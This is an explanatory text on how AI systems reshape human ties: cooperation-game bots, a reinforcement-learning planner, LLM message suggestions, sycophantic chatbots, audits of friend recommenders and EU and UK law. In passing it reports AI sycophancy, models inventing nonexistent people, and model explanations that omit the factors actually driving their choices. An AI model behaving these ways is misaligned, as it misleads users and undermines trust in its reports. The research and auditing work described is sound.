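Two of the experiments use almost the same game. Sixteen people play online, each connected to some of the others, their neighbours. In every round, each player chooses to cooperate or to defect, and the choice applies to all of that player's neighbours at once. A cooperator pays 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives 0.10. A defector pays nothing. If a player has d neighbours and k of them cooperate, the payoffs are

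cooperator: 0.10k − 0.05d

defector: 0.10k

Suppose the six nurses and teachers from the earlier example play one round, with their original seven friendships as the ties. Dev defects and everyone else cooperates.

| Player | Neighbours | Neighbours who cooperate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Dev (defects) | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Ella | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
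| Farid | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The group earns 0.60 in total. If Dev had cooperated, he would have earned 0.10 instead of 0.20, but Ben and Chloe would have gained 0.10 each, and the total would have been 0.70. The group does best when everyone cooperates, yet each player earns more by defecting. Players respond to what their neighbours do, so Ben may defect in the next round. In games like this, cooperation usually declines over time.

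Changing the ties could stop the decline. If Ben and Chloe both drop Dev, he earns nothing and has a reason to start cooperating.

### Bots that offer an exit

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested whether simple bots could increase cooperation by changing the ties in a group. They recruited 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16, and each game lasted 30 rounds. In every round, the software picked about six pairs of players at random and let one person in each pair make or break the tie between them. That person could see whether the other had just cooperated.

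In most groups, the researchers also added 16 bots and attached one to each player. In three versions of the experiment, the bots always cooperated, and in each round a bot could offer its player one extra chance to change a tie with another human. Players could decline. The bots offered the same number of changes in all three versions, and only the choice of which changes to offer differed. The table gives the average share of people who cooperated, across eight groups per version.

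| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a randomly chosen tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The groups whose bots helped them drop defectors happened to start with the least cooperation but finished with the most. Cooperators in these groups formed clusters and gradually came to earn more than defectors. Bots that always cooperated but offered no changes to ties did not stop cooperation from declining, and neither did bots that copied their player's last move. The effect therefore came from changing ties, not from the bots' good behaviour.

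Shirado and Christakis had bots offer players new ties to cooperators, hoping that the contact would lead defectors to cooperate. Instead, it gave defectors more people to exploit, and the cooperators stopped cooperating. Someone inferring the bots' purpose from this result would have concluded that the researchers had designed them to destroy cooperation.

In another version, players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots. Bots that helped people drop defectors still raised cooperation. This suggests that disclosure does not necessarily weaken an AI's influence on ties, at least where people want what it offers. Most players would be glad to lose a defector, so the result is less informative about suggestions that go against a person's interests.

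A second experiment placed one bot, with five ties, in each of eight groups. If a player tied to the bot had cooperated but had a neighbour who defected, the bot suggested dropping that neighbour. If the player's neighbours had all cooperated too, the bot suggested adding another cooperator. If the player had defected, the bot cut its tie to that player and formed one with a cooperator. Cooperation rose again. By the later rounds, the bot was mostly suggesting new ties. Such suggestions had ruined cooperation when bots made them from the start, but they worked here because the bot made them only to players whose neighbours all cooperated.

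### A planner that learned by trial and error

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' strategies by hand, but in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) chose only the goal and used software to find a strategy. Their "social planner", developed at Google DeepMind, was a neural network that took as input all the ties in a group and each player's latest choice. After each round it recommended making or breaking particular ties, and the players could accept or reject each recommendation.

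The researchers trained the planner by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The reward combined the players' capital with a measure of the quality of the recommendations. Training took far more rounds than people could play, so the researchers built simulated players and fitted them to the behaviour of real players. A simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its disposition, how many neighbours it had and how many of those had cooperated. Its chance of accepting a recommendation depended on whether the planner proposed making or breaking a tie and whether the other player had just cooperated. The researchers trained 30 copies of the planner from different random starting points, for up to 50 million rounds each. The copies learned similar strategies, and the researchers tested one of them on people.

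The researchers compared the planner with three others in groups of 16 people who played 15 rounds. Cooperation started at an average of 69.5 per cent across all groups.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random changes to 30% of possible ties | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rules that separate defectors from cooperators and connect cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
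| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained planner's groups finished 35 percentage points above those with fixed ties. But random recommendations alone produced a gain of 14 points, presumably because players could choose which ones to accept. The other 21 points came from the planner's choice of whom to connect and separate.

The rule-based planner followed the approach that had worked for Shirado and Christakis, but cooperation under it fell below its starting level. The games were half as long and had no cooperative bots among the players. Either difference might explain the weaker result, so the exact percentages from one experiment may not hold in another.

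### Working out the planner's strategy

McKee and colleagues knew the planner's goal but not how it achieved that goal, so they counted its recommendations. It proposed 99 per cent of the missing ties between cooperators and almost never recommended breaking existing ones. It recommended breaking almost every tie between two defectors. Between a cooperator and a defector, it proposed 58 per cent of missing ties and recommended breaking 50 per cent of existing ones.

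The average defector received 1.4 suggestions per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four. Over the game, the planner also became more likely to recommend that cooperators and defectors break their ties. The network usually ended up with a densely connected core, made up almost entirely of cooperators, and defectors at the edge, each tied to a few cooperators.

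In the six-person example, a planner like this would propose the five missing ties among Ana, Ben, Chloe, Ella and Farid. Early in the game, it would probably leave Dev's ties to Ben and Chloe in place. If everyone accepted and then played as before, the five cooperators would earn 0.18 each on average, up from 0.08, and Dev would still earn 0.20.

Defectors also did well in the real games, where their average payoff never fell below that of cooperators. The prospect of higher earnings therefore cannot explain why people cooperated more. A defector whose few neighbours all cooperate stands out, and McKee and colleagues suggest that a wish to be fair or to fit in probably played a part.

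To check that they had understood the strategy, the researchers wrote a much simpler planner that looked up each recommendation in a table, using only the two players' last choices and the round number. It recommended breaking a tie between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, it raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had. Cooperation fell under another planner, which created a similar number of ties without regard to who had cooperated, and fell even faster under one that made as many ties as possible.

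These tests are good evidence that the strategy works for the reasons the researchers give. They also show that people can sometimes explain an opaque system's influence on a network well enough to reproduce it with a few rules. McKee and colleagues had a complete record of the recommendations and could run new experiments, advantages that an outside auditor of a platform usually lacks. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a similar exercise, in which researchers trained a planner to distribute resources across a network and then condensed its strategy into simple rules. The players were all simulated, and the planner did not change the ties between them.

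The trained planner began by connecting defectors with cooperators and later recommended more breaks between them. Shirado and Christakis' single bot began by separating people and later connected them. Both raised cooperation, but because each changed its approach during the game, an observer who saw only a few rounds could easily have misjudged the AI's strategy.

### Suggested words and a free choice of group

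The planner and the bots influenced ties by naming particular people. *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) tested an AI that only suggested what to write. Participants joined sessions of six to 15 people, split into groups of two to four, and discussed a contested political topic such as immigration or gun control. After three minutes, each person could stay, join another group or start a new one. They did this four times.

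The researchers randomly assigned 60 sessions to three conditions, 20 to each. In one condition, people wrote all their own messages. In the other two, the language model GPT-4o suggested a new message whenever someone in the group posted, and participants could send it with one click, edit it or ignore it. For "individual assistance", the researchers instructed the model to reinforce the participant's own view, "even if it is divisive". With "relational assistance", the model also took account of the other members' views and looked for common ground, while staying consistent with the participant's opinion.

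In 2026 the researchers added 20 sessions without AI suggestions, in which they used an on-screen notice to tell people to follow the relational strategy themselves. This brought the total to 711 people in 80 sessions.

To measure segregation by opinion, the researchers used stance assortativity, which is the correlation between the opinions of people who share a group. Opinions run from −3 to 3. For every pair of people in the same group, with opinions x and y,

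assortativity = average of (x − m)(y − m) / s²

where m is the mean opinion and s² is the variance, counting each person once for every partner they have. A score of 1 means that people share groups only with those who hold the same opinion. Lower scores mean more mixing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each score 2 on a topic, and Dev, Ella and Farid each score −2, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 4. If the first three form one group and the other three form another, there are six pairs within the groups, and both people in each pair agree. The product of their scores is 4 for every pair, so assortativity is 4 / 4 = 1. If Chloe and Dev then swap groups, two pairs agree (Ana with Ben, and Ella with Farid), while the other four disagree and have a product of −4 each. The average product is (2 × 4 − 4 × 4) / 6, or about −1.33, so assortativity falls to about −0.33 even though no one's opinion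 has changed.

### What the suggestions changed

In the sessions with relational assistance, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the experiment, roughly a tenth of the drop in the example. Without assistance, it stayed level or rose slightly. The trend in assortativity was 0.056 per round lower with relational assistance than with no assistance (95 per cent interval 0.017 to 0.095). Over four opportunities to switch groups, this amounts to a difference of about 0.22 (interval 0.07 to 0.38).

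With individual assistance, the trend differed from that in unassisted sessions by only −0.010 per round (−0.049 to 0.029), which is too little to distinguish from chance. But the suggestions did increase the average distance in opinion between groups, which grew by 0.108 points per round without assistance and by a further 0.184 with it (0.058 to 0.310). People also gained conversation partners faster with assistance, as many gathered in one large group while others left it. A large group contains most of the pairs, so it largely determines the assortativity score, which may barely change when a few like-minded people leave.

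Telling people to use the relational strategy did not detectably change the network. The trend in assortativity was 0.0005 per round (−0.025 to 0.026). Huq and colleagues suggest that the AI was more effective because it repeatedly supplied suitable words, with little effort from the user.

The comparison with the instruction is weaker than the rest of the experiment, however, because the researchers ran those sessions separately instead of assigning people at random to all four conditions. On a scale of emotional tone from −1 to 1, the instruction also made messages only 0.036 more positive than in unassisted sessions, compared with 0.136 for relational assistance. The instruction may have failed because people only partly followed it, in which case a more forceful one or some practice might have worked.

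About a third of participants changed groups after each round, and the rate was similar in all three randomised conditions. Only 6.4 per cent changed their stated opinion at any point. The suggestions altered which groups people ended up in, but not how often they moved or, for the most part, what they believed.

The likely explanation is that friendlier conversation made disagreement easier to bear. In unassisted sessions, people wrote less positively when the rest of their group disagreed with them more, but relational assistance almost removed this tendency. Groups that exchanged many positive messages also tended to become more mixed in the next round. This is only a correlation, its interval barely excludes zero, and Huq and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could explain it.

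The model wrote 37 per cent of the messages in the relational sessions and 45 per cent in the individual ones. Participants sent 96 per cent of the suggestions they used without editing them. Yet those who relied most on the relational suggestions did not end up among people with more varied opinions than those who relied on them least did. The friendlier tone reached everyone in the conversation, including people who wrote all their own messages. An auditor who compared heavy and light users of a message assistant could therefore miss its effect on the network.

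The model followed a prompt about tone and common ground, and this led to more mixed groups, although the model had no instruction to change who talked to whom and no way to do so directly. A company that makes message assistants could cause such a change unintentionally, or could choose a prompt for that purpose.

### From half an hour to a friendship

These experiments show that an AI can shift who associates with whom towards an aim its designers set, and that it can do this without choosing the people. They are a poor guide to how much an AI could change people's friendships.

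Participants in McKee and colleagues' experiment finished in under half an hour and earned about 12 dollars. Dropping a neighbour took a click and had no consequences outside the game. In Shirado and Christakis' version, players knew each other by randomly generated names and learned little about a possible partner beyond whether that person had just cooperated. Friends know far more about each other, and someone who falls out with a colleague or a cousin usually has to keep seeing them. The AI also had unusually good information, since no platform records which of its members are generous to their friends.

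The discussion experiment is closer to ordinary life because people talked about real topics and held real opinions, but they were still strangers who could freely leave a group. Huq and colleagues point out that many relationships in workplaces, families and schools are fixed, so the same suggestions there might change how much people take part instead of whom they are with.

For these reasons, the experiments probably exaggerate how quickly an AI could rearrange existing friendships. They might be more accurate for new online contacts, since people on social platforms also make and drop ties with a click. The sessions were also too short to show whether small effects build up over months, as they did in some of the simulations.

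Other recent experiments are closer to personal relationships, but the AI in them is a conversation partner and does not arrange ties. In Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), 975 people played a game in which they chose partners from small groups of humans and bots run by a language model. They learned to prefer trustworthy bots to human partners. An AI can therefore affect human ties by being chosen as a partner in place of a person.

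An AI can also affect how people treat those they already know. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested sycophantic chatbots, which readily affirm whatever the user thinks, in conversations about personal conflicts. Participants who discussed a conflict with one were 10 per cent less willing to try to repair the relationship than those who used a non-sycophantic chatbot. When participants only read a hypothetical conversation, the difference was 28 per cent. The study measured stated intentions and does not show that any friendship ended.

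In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

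But the two groups reported spending about the same amount of time with other people. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed how people felt about their relationships but not how they behaved. A slight loss of satisfaction may take more than three weeks to affect whom people see, or it may never have that effect.

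## Audits by outside researchers and under the law

Laboratory researchers have a complete record of what an AI suggested, and companies can assign users to different algorithms at random. Outside auditors usually have neither advantage. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by how much of a system they can inspect. A company's own staff can examine its models and data, and regulators can demand some of the same material. Independent researchers and ordinary users typically cannot see inside the system, so they can only give it inputs and record its outputs.

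### Twenty invented Twitter users

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers use artificial accounts to supply the inputs. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) used this method to examine Twitter's Who to Follow during the 2022 US midterm elections. The researchers created 20 accounts, four for each of five close Senate races. In each race, two accounts began by following the Democratic candidate and two began by following the Republican. The accounts had nondescript names, no photographs and no interests selected at sign-up, so Twitter had little information about them beyond the candidate they followed.

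From September 21, one account in each pair followed people through recommendations. Twice a day, a program logged in, followed the two or three accounts in the Who to Follow box, refreshed the page and did the same again, ignoring paid placements. For the other account, the program used what the researchers call social endorsement. It took the latest 200 tweets from the accounts already followed, listed everyone they had retweeted, and followed six at random, with those retweeted most often more likely to be chosen. None of the 20 accounts posted or liked anything.

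For comparison, the researchers sampled 100 recent followers of each candidate. After deletions and suspensions, 928 remained in total. Each artificial account stopped following new accounts once it followed as many as the median person in its candidate's sample, which took three to eight weeks.

The researchers then measured how closely each account's contacts were connected to each other, using density and reciprocity. Density is the share of possible follows among the contacts that exist. Four people have 12 possible follows among them, so three follows give a density of 0.25. Reciprocity is the share of follows that are returned. If two of those three follows are between people who follow each other, reciprocity is two thirds.

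They also labelled the contacts' politics. An account counted as left- or right-leaning if at least 80 per cent of its retweets of political influencers favoured that side. All other accounts, including those that shared no political content, counted as neutral.

| First account followed | Network | Density | Reciprocity | Contacts on the candidate's side | Contacts' tweets about false or misleading election stories |
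|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Grown by recommender | 0.18 | 0.77 | 41% | 0.08% |
| Democrat | Grown by social endorsement | 0.07 | 0.61 | 51% | 0.07% |
| Democrat | Real followers | Not measured | Not measured | 47% | 0.11% |
| Republican | Grown by recommender | 0.19 | 0.72 | 20% | 0.21% |
| Republican | Grown by social endorsement | 0.13 | 0.61 | 79% | 0.74% |
| Republican | Real followers | Not measured | Not measured | 43% | 0.62% |

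The recommender led its accounts into dense, reciprocal neighbourhoods, which researchers often treat as a sign of an echo chamber. But these neighbourhoods were less politically uniform than those that grew through social endorsement. The difference was large for accounts that started with a Republican and modest for accounts that started with a Democrat.

Accounts can follow a less uniform set of people without following more opponents. Duskin and colleagues also calculated an index, (external ties − internal ties) / all ties, and took high values to mean a greater share of cross-party ties. But five of their six values match what the formula gives if neutral accounts count as external. For the Republican accounts that used the recommender, 80.4 per cent minus 19.6 per cent gives 0.61, the published value. An account that followed four footballers for every Republican would score about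 the same. Two of the accounts that started out Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts, but the recommender may have led others away from politics.

Each group had only five accounts, and one group dropped to four when Twitter suspended an account. The earliest suggestions depended on a single follow and on chance, and they influenced all the later ones, so two accounts with identical instructions could diverge widely. Neither comparison shows a network without the recommender. People tend to retweet their own side, so a network grown through retweets is a partisan baseline, and the real followers had probably used Who to Follow themselves. The audit is evidence of what the recommender offered in late 2022, but not of how many ties it caused.

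### An account that accepts everything

Few people behave like these accounts. In Twitter's experiment on new users, only about 2 per cent of those eligible followed exactly the 20 accounts on the list.

Suppose Who to Follow offers Ana ten accounts, two of them right-leaning. If she follows all ten, a fifth of her new contacts are right-leaning. If she follows both right-leaning accounts but only one of the other eight, the share is two thirds. Her choices then affect the next batch of suggestions. A test account that follows every suggestion and a person who is selective can therefore end up with very different networks from the same starting list. The politics of the real followers' networks fell between those of the two kinds of artificial network, as one would expect if both the software and people's choices matter.

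The auditor's other settings also matter. *Auditing the audits* (2024) simulated the feeds of 6,363 French Twitter users over 15 days, ordering tweets either by time or by the predicted chance of a like or retweet. The study examined which posts people see, not whom they are advised to follow, but auditors of systems that recommend people have to make similar choices.

An audit's results depend partly on how many accounts its sock puppets follow. When simulated users followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. When they followed realistic numbers of accounts, the median ages were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An auditor whose sock puppets followed too few accounts would therefore find a gap of two hours, when the gap for typical users is nearly four. Reading too little of the feed makes the effect of ranking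 look larger than it is. An auditor who recorded only the first ten tweets would conclude that ranking cut the variety of authors by 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for sessions of realistic length.

Averages can also mislead by hiding differences between groups of users. When the researchers separated users by their politics, the ranked feed mostly favoured whichever side the user was already on. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed far-left users 42 per cent more tweets from communist members of parliament and 31 per cent fewer from centrists. The average across all users looks like a bias towards the right, because the ranked feed showed tweets from far-right members 70 per cent more often overall.

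Even the direction of an effect can depend on the measure. For far-left users, ranking made tweets from members of the left-wing party LFI appear 34 per cent more often, but reduced the number of users who saw at least one by 10 per cent. An audit of friend suggestions could have the same problem if it counted how often the software suggests members of a minority instead of how many users see at least one.

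Duskin and colleagues avoided one of these pitfalls by giving their accounts networks that matched the size of real followers' networks. But their accounts never liked a post, so the audit cannot show how the recommender responds to people who do. Researchers can no longer repeat the audit in the same form because Twitter has restricted their access to its data.

### Records donated by users

Data donation uses data from real users instead of artificial ones. Volunteers either install software that records what a platform shows them, as some participants did in the experiment on X's feed, or request their own data from the company and pass it on. *Auditing the audits* used a browser add-on called Horus to learn how people respond to tweets. Horus had 2,258 installations, and 739 of its users were active on Twitter. By January 2024, it had recorded 16.7 million appearances of tweets on volunteers'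 screens, 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets.

The same method could show which suggested friends Ana accepted and which she ignored. With enough volunteers, researchers could test whether people more readily accept suggested friends from their own group, an assumption that changed the results of several simulations. The records would not show whom Ana would have met without the software, or which candidates it considered but never displayed.

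Volunteers may also differ from other users, since people who let researchers watch their screens are likely to be unusually interested in the subject or unusually relaxed about privacy. A browser add-on doesn't record what people see in a phone app, where they may get many of their friend suggestions.

### Asking a language model for names

People also ask language models to suggest an expert, a supervisor or a doctor. The model then recommends people without a membership list to choose from, and it can name someone who doesn't exist. Such systems are easier to audit than a social network because auditors can use a program to send thousands of questions without contacting any of the people named.

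Three studies that share the main title *Whose Name Comes Up?* have tested how models recommend scholars. Barolo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name physicists and compared the answers with publication records. They found inconsistencies and biases in every model, including a tendency to name too many men, white scholars and highly cited senior figures.

The largest of the three, by Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), covered 43 models and six fields. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a PhD student looking for an adviser or a director looking to hire, in one of five countries, and asked it for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in a particular specialism. They wrote 2,160 such prompts in three languages and put each to every model ten times, making 928,800 queries. They checked the names against a database of 6.7 million researchers.

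Longer lists had more errors. Among the names that belonged to real researchers, the share working in the requested field was about 30 percentage points lower when the prompt asked for five people instead of one, and 42 points lower when it asked for ten. Models were also about 33 points worse at finding junior professors than senior ones. Part of that gap may come from how "junior" was defined. Junior professors had to have published their first paper within the past ten years, so naming someone who became a professor 12 years after their first paper counted as an error.

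The country named in the prompt affected which scholars the models listed. The share of listed scholars who worked in the named country was about 30 percentage points lower for Ecuador than for Germany. Prompts set in Japan produced the most uniform lists and the most prominent scholars. The choice of model affected the mix of people much less, so an audit that tries many models with one prompt could miss most of the variation.

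Some results are partly a matter of arithmetic. The studies measure parity as

parity = 1 − ½ × the sum of |share in the list − share in the field| over all groups

In a field where a fifth of scholars are women, a one-name list scores 0.8 for gender parity if it names a man and 0.2 if it names a woman. A system that drew names at random would average 0.68 with one name and 0.90 with ten, although it would be equally fair in both cases. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that asking for ten names instead of one raised gender parity by about 0.20, and they attribute such increases to list length, not fairer selection.

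Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested whether users can fix these problems themselves, and found no remedy that improved both accuracy and parity. They asked 22 models to name physicists twice a day for 31 days. When they asked for a gender-balanced list, variety rose but more of the names failed to match a real physicist in the records. Accuracy fell furthest when they asked only for women, whereas asking only for men had little effect. A conference organiser looking for female speakers would get less reliable names than one looking for men. Letting two of Google's Gemini models search the web kept accuracy at least as high but reduced the variety of gender and ethnicity.

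The proprietary models also named physicists who were more closely connected by co-authorship than those named by open models. A chatbot can therefore favour an established circle, much as a friend-of-friend recommender does, even without anyone's contact list.

In contrast, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found almost no gender gap. It asked three models to recommend academic papers, and the proportion of men among the recommended authors was close to the real proportion. A model may recommend different people when asked for papers than when asked for experts. All these scholar audits tested models older than the best now available and inferred gender and ethnicity from names, a method that can be wrong for individuals.

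Such audits can't easily show whether a name itself influences the model, because real scholars also differ in their work and reputation. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) solves this by randomly varying doctors' names, ratings, fees and other attributes. Names that suggested a woman or a Hispanic, South Asian or Black doctor raised the chance of a recommendation by one to three percentage points compared with names that suggested a white man. Lowering the fee for a visit by $7 to $14 had the same effect, while being first on the list had the same effect as lowering the fee by $11.

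Names and list position never appeared in the models' explanations of their choices. An auditor who read only those explanations would have concluded that neither affected the choices.

### Which source put Dev on the list

Auditors with access to a company's software can still misjudge why a recommender suggested someone, because the same candidate may come from several sources. Suppose that shared contacts and employer records both supply Dev as a suggestion for Ana. If an auditor switches off only one of these sources, Dev stays on the list because of the other, so testing one source at a time suggests that neither is responsible.

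*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts a source as responsible for an outcome if removing it would change the outcome, possibly only after other changes that leave the outcome as it was. Turning off shared contacts doesn't change Dev's place, but that place then depends entirely on employer records, so employer records are responsible. Shared contacts are also responsible, because Dev's place depends on them when employer records are off.

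A source can also keep someone off a list without ever evaluating them. One of the researchers' film recommenders had nine sources and left *Mary Poppins* out of a user's top ten. A source that had never proposed the film supported its competitors. Switching off that source alone changed nothing, and neither did switching off three others. But when the researchers switched off all four, the film rose to sixth place. Similarly, the source that keeps Farid off Ana's list might have no data on him.

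Li and colleagues examined 258,809 cases from film and shopping data and found at least one responsible component in 4 to 16 per cent of cases, depending on the data and the design of the system. In the remaining cases, no combination of the switches they tested changed the outcome, so any explanation had to lie elsewhere, for example in the final ranking model. Switching components off one at a time would have identified at most 7.45 per cent of the responsible components.

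The method requires rerunning the whole system for every combination of switch settings, which means 512 runs for nine sources. Li and colleagues do not claim this is practical on a large commercial platform, and they did not test it on people recommenders. Outsiders could attempt it only with the company's cooperation or a legal right to demand that cooperation.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act creates some of these rights. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

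| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except those of small firms | Explain in the terms of service the main criteria that recommenders use and how users can change them |
| 34 | Very large services | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks from recommenders |
| 35 | Very large services | Take reasonable measures to reduce those risks |
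| 36 | Very large services | Take extra measures in a serious public emergency if the Commission requires them |
| 37 | Very large services | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Very large services | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Very large services | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data |

The act defines a recommender as a system that suggests information to users or determines its order. A suggested profile is a kind of information, so People You May Know and Who to Follow very probably qualify.

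It is less clear what a people recommender without profiling would look like. European data protection law defines profiling as using personal data to evaluate or predict, for example, a person's interests or behaviour. Friend-of-friend recommendation arguably does this, since it uses Ana's contacts to predict whom she will want to know. A version without profiling might have to show everyone the same popular accounts, which would protect privacy but give those accounts even more attention.

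The risk assessments must cover harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and people's well-being, among other things. A company might therefore have to consider whether its suggestions put children in contact with predators. But the act doesn't require platforms to assess how many friendships their recommenders cause or whether the recommenders make networks more segregated, so even a long assessment can omit both.

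Article 40 lets researchers study publicly accessible data or apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. For internal data, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create serious security risks.

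Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The rules' examples of data they can request include relationship networks, recommendation data and A/B test results. In principle, a research team could now ask a company for its experiments on friend suggestions, which are the best available evidence on the ties those suggestions cause. Access to public data has also caused disputes. In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers the access the law requires.

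### What the official audits checked

The annual audits under Article 37 are potentially the most powerful of these tools, because the auditors can go inside the company. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

The audits checked different things when assessing whether users could control their recommendations. YouTube's auditors compared the results before and after changing the settings. They reported that the settings influenced the results, but not by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the option. EY's reports on the two platforms were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms have different users and uses.

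KPMG was more candid in its audit of TikTok, reporting that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommenders over the audit period. It therefore could not establish whether users' settings had worked throughout. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while other platforms received positive ones after checks that Solarova and colleagues consider no more convincing. If regulators and the press accept such conclusions without question, auditors have little incentive to admit what they could not verify.

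EY's audits also differed from each other in what they accepted as evidence of a user's age, which matters because platforms must not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors. For Meta, EY accepted users' stated ages. For YouTube, it said it had validated the system for telling minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures.

One problem is that the firms used methods from financial auditing, such as interviewing managers and inspecting documents and code. These methods suit accounting controls that work the same way from month to month. But a recommender changes as engineers retrain it and run experiments, so a check on one day is weak evidence about the rest of the year. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors. However, Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests.

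They recommend adding sock-puppet audits to the official ones. In their example, accounts posing as teenagers and adults with the same interests use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditors count the advertisements related to those interests. If the teenage accounts do not see significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adult accounts, the auditors conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

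That last step is mistaken. A small or noisy test can easily miss a real difference, so a platform could fail just because the auditors used too few accounts. The study of doctors' names took a sounder approach. The researchers decided beforehand how small a difference would count as equal treatment, then tested whether the results fell within that range.

An auditor could use a similar method to check whether the non-profiling option on a people recommender works, which inspecting the settings page would not reveal. The auditor would create two artificial accounts with very different contacts and histories, then switch profiling off on both. If the option worked, their suggestions would differ no more than those of two identical accounts.

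### Suggesting children's accounts in the UK

The UK has a rule specifically for people recommenders. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, included it in codes of practice that took effect in March 2025. Under it, services with a high risk of grooming, and large services with a medium risk, should not suggest new contacts to children or suggest children's accounts to other users. Companies can protect children in other ways, but following the code is the simplest way to show they comply with the act.

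This rule is easier to audit than a general duty to reduce risk, because a single suggestion of a child's account is evidence of a failure. A tester could create one account for a fictional 14-year-old and another for an adult with many of the same contacts, then check whether the software suggests the child to the adult. The tester could also create a third account, identical to the child's except for an adult's age, to check whether the software would have suggested the child if it had treated the child as an adult.

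Finding no failures is less conclusive than finding one, because after 300 independent checks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule also protects children only if the service identifies them as children. A child who signed up with a false date of birth may continue to appear in strangers' suggestions.

### Matchmakers and personal agents

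These laws were written with social networks and search engines in mind, and they fit newer AI intermediaries less well. A dating app where members browse each other's profiles is probably an online platform under the Digital Services Act, which covers services that store users' information and distribute it to the public. A matchmaker like Known, which shows a profile only to a chosen match, could argue that it distributes nothing to the public. Even if that argument failed, a small company would be exempt from Article 27, and a service with fewer than 45 million EU users would not have to arrange an audit or give researchers access to its data.

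A personal agent fits the definition even less well. When a dot emails potential customers or rearranges volunteers' shifts, it acts on its owner's instructions and doesn't publish anyone's content. If a company offers an agent inside a very large platform, as Meta does with Muse on Instagram, the platform's risk assessment arguably must cover it, because Article 34 extends to related systems. If the same agent were sold separately, that duty might not apply.

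The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, applies mainly to search services and to services where one user can encounter content from another. It would cover most matchmakers, but generally not an assistant that talks only to its owner. The assistant's effect on other people would fall mostly under general data protection law, which gives people a right to obtain their personal data from companies of any size. However, Farid is unlikely to request his data from an agent he has never heard of.

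### People who never agreed to an audit

Audits of people recommenders inevitably involve people who have not volunteered. Duskin and colleagues' accounts followed 7,693 Twitter users, and the researchers collected those users' tweets. The comparison involved another 928 people and everyone those people followed. The University of Washington decided that the study did not involve human subjects, but the researchers still took precautions. Their accounts never contacted anyone, followed at most 12 people a day and did not impersonate real users, and the researchers reported politics only for groups.

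A fake profile on a dating service could waste someone's time and raise false hopes, whereas a silent follower on Twitter barely affects the person followed. On FirstDate, which gives each member one match at a time, a fake profile would take up a real person's only match for that cycle. Auditors of such services should therefore use a copy of the system with invented members, or recruit volunteers who know that some matches are tests. Both methods are less realistic than a secret test, but they don't deceive people who are looking for a partner.

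Data donation has a similar problem, since Ana can agree to share her screen but cannot agree for the people suggested to her. The add-on could reduce the risk by processing the list on her computer and sending researchers only what they need, such as the number of contacts she shares with each person and whether she accepted. Names and photographs would never leave her device, but researchers could not check details later. Even anonymous network data can sometimes identify people, so researchers should also restrict access and avoid publishing results for very small groups.

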